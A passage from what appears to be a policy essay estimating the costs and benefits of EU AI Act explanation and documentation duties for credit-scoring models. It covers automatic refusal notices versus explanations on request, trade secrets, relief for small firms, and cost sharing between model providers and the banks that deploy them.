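For 20,000 refusals, this is 2.5%. If the bank already has a suitable tool, it falls to 0.625%, or 125 people. If only one person in a thousand asks, answering requests costs the bank €1,600, which is less than any automatic system would cost.

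That last figure also shows a bad incentive. If people have to invoke the right, each person who learns about it may cost the bank €80, so the bank saves money by mentioning it at the bottom of a long privacy policy. An automatic duty removes this incentive, because the bank pays for the notice whether or not the applicant knows about the right.

Automatic notices will also prompt some people to complain. If 1% of the 20,000 recipients do so and each complaint costs €80 to handle, the bank pays another €16,000. Part of that money will go to handling complaints about real mistakes, which the notices are meant to help people find.

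Paying officers to oversee the scores can cost more than either kind of letter. If an officer spends 15 seconds reading the reasons beside each of the 100,000 scores, the reading takes 417 hours and costs about €13,300 at €32 an hour. A proper five-minute review of every file would cost about €267,000. The reading time is worth paying for only if the reasons help officers catch errors, and most experiments with explanations have found little sign that they do. Showing reasons only for cases near the cutoff would reduce the cost.

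Using a less accurate model could also cost more than everything in the table. If a readable model is half a percentage point less accurate, the bank makes 500 more mistakes a year. At an average loss of €200 each, those mistakes cost the bank €100,000, not counting applicants' losses. Readable models are often nearly as accurate for this kind of data. If the bank's readable model is just as accurate, the bank loses nothing by using it and may not need most of the €30,000 tool.

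### The price of a secret

Companies often say that their largest cost is the loss of trade secrets, but the official estimates barely account for it. Renda and colleagues allow 13 hours, worth €416, for protecting confidential information. That covers the work of blacking out parts of a document, but not what a provider loses if a competitor copies its model.

How much disclosure harms a provider depends on who receives the information. A competitor can learn very little from a refusal letter with two reasons and a target income, although someone who collected thousands of such letters could learn a lot about the model. The technical file could reveal much more, but it goes to a regulator that has to keep it confidential. Publishing the same file would do the provider far more harm. A general complaint about trade secrets is therefore a better argument against publication than against either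 duty as the EU has written it.

Explanations can also help applicants game the model. Once applicants learn that a detail nobody checks improves their chances, the bank has to start checking that detail or drop it from the model.

### What the letters might be worth

The official estimates for credit notices and the 2021 study for the Commission cover only the cost of compliance. They don't include how many wrong decisions the duties correct, so they can't show whether the duties are worth having.

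In the worked example, the tool and the notices cost €40,000 for 20,000 people, or €2 each. If one notice in a thousand leads to a corrected decision, the bank pays €2,000 for each of twenty corrections. If the bank instead explains only on request, and one in ten of the 200 people who ask finds a mistake, it also makes twenty corrections, at €800 each.

A duty to explain on request can look efficient because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to ask, but it will miss people who had no reason to suspect one. If the notices corrected 60 decisions instead of 20, each correction would cost about €670, less than one made through requests. A regulator could find out which approach costs less per correction by having lenders report how many decisions they changed after an explanation. This reporting would cost little, because a lender has to record the change anyway.

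Even this comparison leaves out the value of being able to plan after a correct refusal, and the benefit when an examiner finds discrimination in the provider's file. The value of documentation may depend on a few such findings, which a yearly average would not show.

### Small firms

Fixed costs are hardest on firms that make few decisions. The €4,390 file adds about four cents per decision for a firm that makes 100,000 decisions, but almost €9 for one that makes 500. Intellera (2022), a consultancy that studied the Act's effect on smaller companies, warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple them.

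The same dispute over the 2021 study was also about how high those costs would be. The Center for Data Innovation claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that needed a quality management system. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that this was false. Renda and colleagues had quoted an expert who put the one-off cost of such a system at €80,000 to €160,000 for a firm with 100 employees. Even this lower figure is many times the cost of the documentation, and it could keep a new company out of the market. A firm that already has a quality system, as most makers of medical devices do, would pay much less.

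The companies in the study suggested sharing the cost of testing and legal advice. This should work well for documentation, since small providers of hiring software need much the same template and many of the same tests. The cost of individual explanations is harder to share because each company has to run its own model on its own applicants, though the companies could use common software.

Governments usually help small firms by requiring less of them. In the EU, even small mid-caps can use the simplified documentation. WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* describes these as companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in yearly turnover. American creditors that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the reasons for their decisions orally.

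The American test is better because it measures how many people a creditor affects. A start-up with 20 employees can sell a scoring model to 50 banks and affect more people than a company a hundred times its size. Excusing it from part of the file because it has few staff would save some money but increase the risk. A small lender that buys the model and refuses 60 people a year has a much stronger claim to relief.

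### When the provider has the information and the deployer owes the explanation

Renda and colleagues noticed that one system could involve several companies, each of which might have to prove that it complied. They thought it would be cheapest for the developer to get the system certified once and then sell it to many deployers, who would pay their share of the certification cost through the price.

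The same reasoning applies to explanation tools. If 50 banks use one scoring model and each builds its own €90,000 tool, they spend €4.5 million. If the provider builds one tool for €90,000 and each bank spends €10,000 connecting and testing it, the total is €590,000. The provider can also build a better tool, because it knows how the model works and the banks may not have access to that information.

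Market incentives alone may not lead a provider to build an explanation tool. Article 86 doesn't require the provider to explain decisions to applicants, so the provider gains from building the tool only if its customers will pay for it or would otherwise switch to another provider. A small lender with only one possible supplier may have to accept a fee for every explanation. At €50 each, for example, the provider's fixed cost would become a cost to the lender that rises with every request, giving the lender even more reason to hope that applicants don't ask.

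The arrangement also stops working when a deployer changes the model it bought. If a bank retrains the model on its own customers, the provider's accuracy figures no longer describe the model in use. Renda and colleagues suggest separate certificates in that case, with the provider responsible for its training data and the deployer for the data it added. The bank would have to pay for new tests, and it could no longer assume that the provider's explanation tool worked on the retrained model. A bank that wants to keep sharing the cost of explanation and documentation therefore has a reason not to retrain, even when retraining would make the model more accurate for its own applicants.
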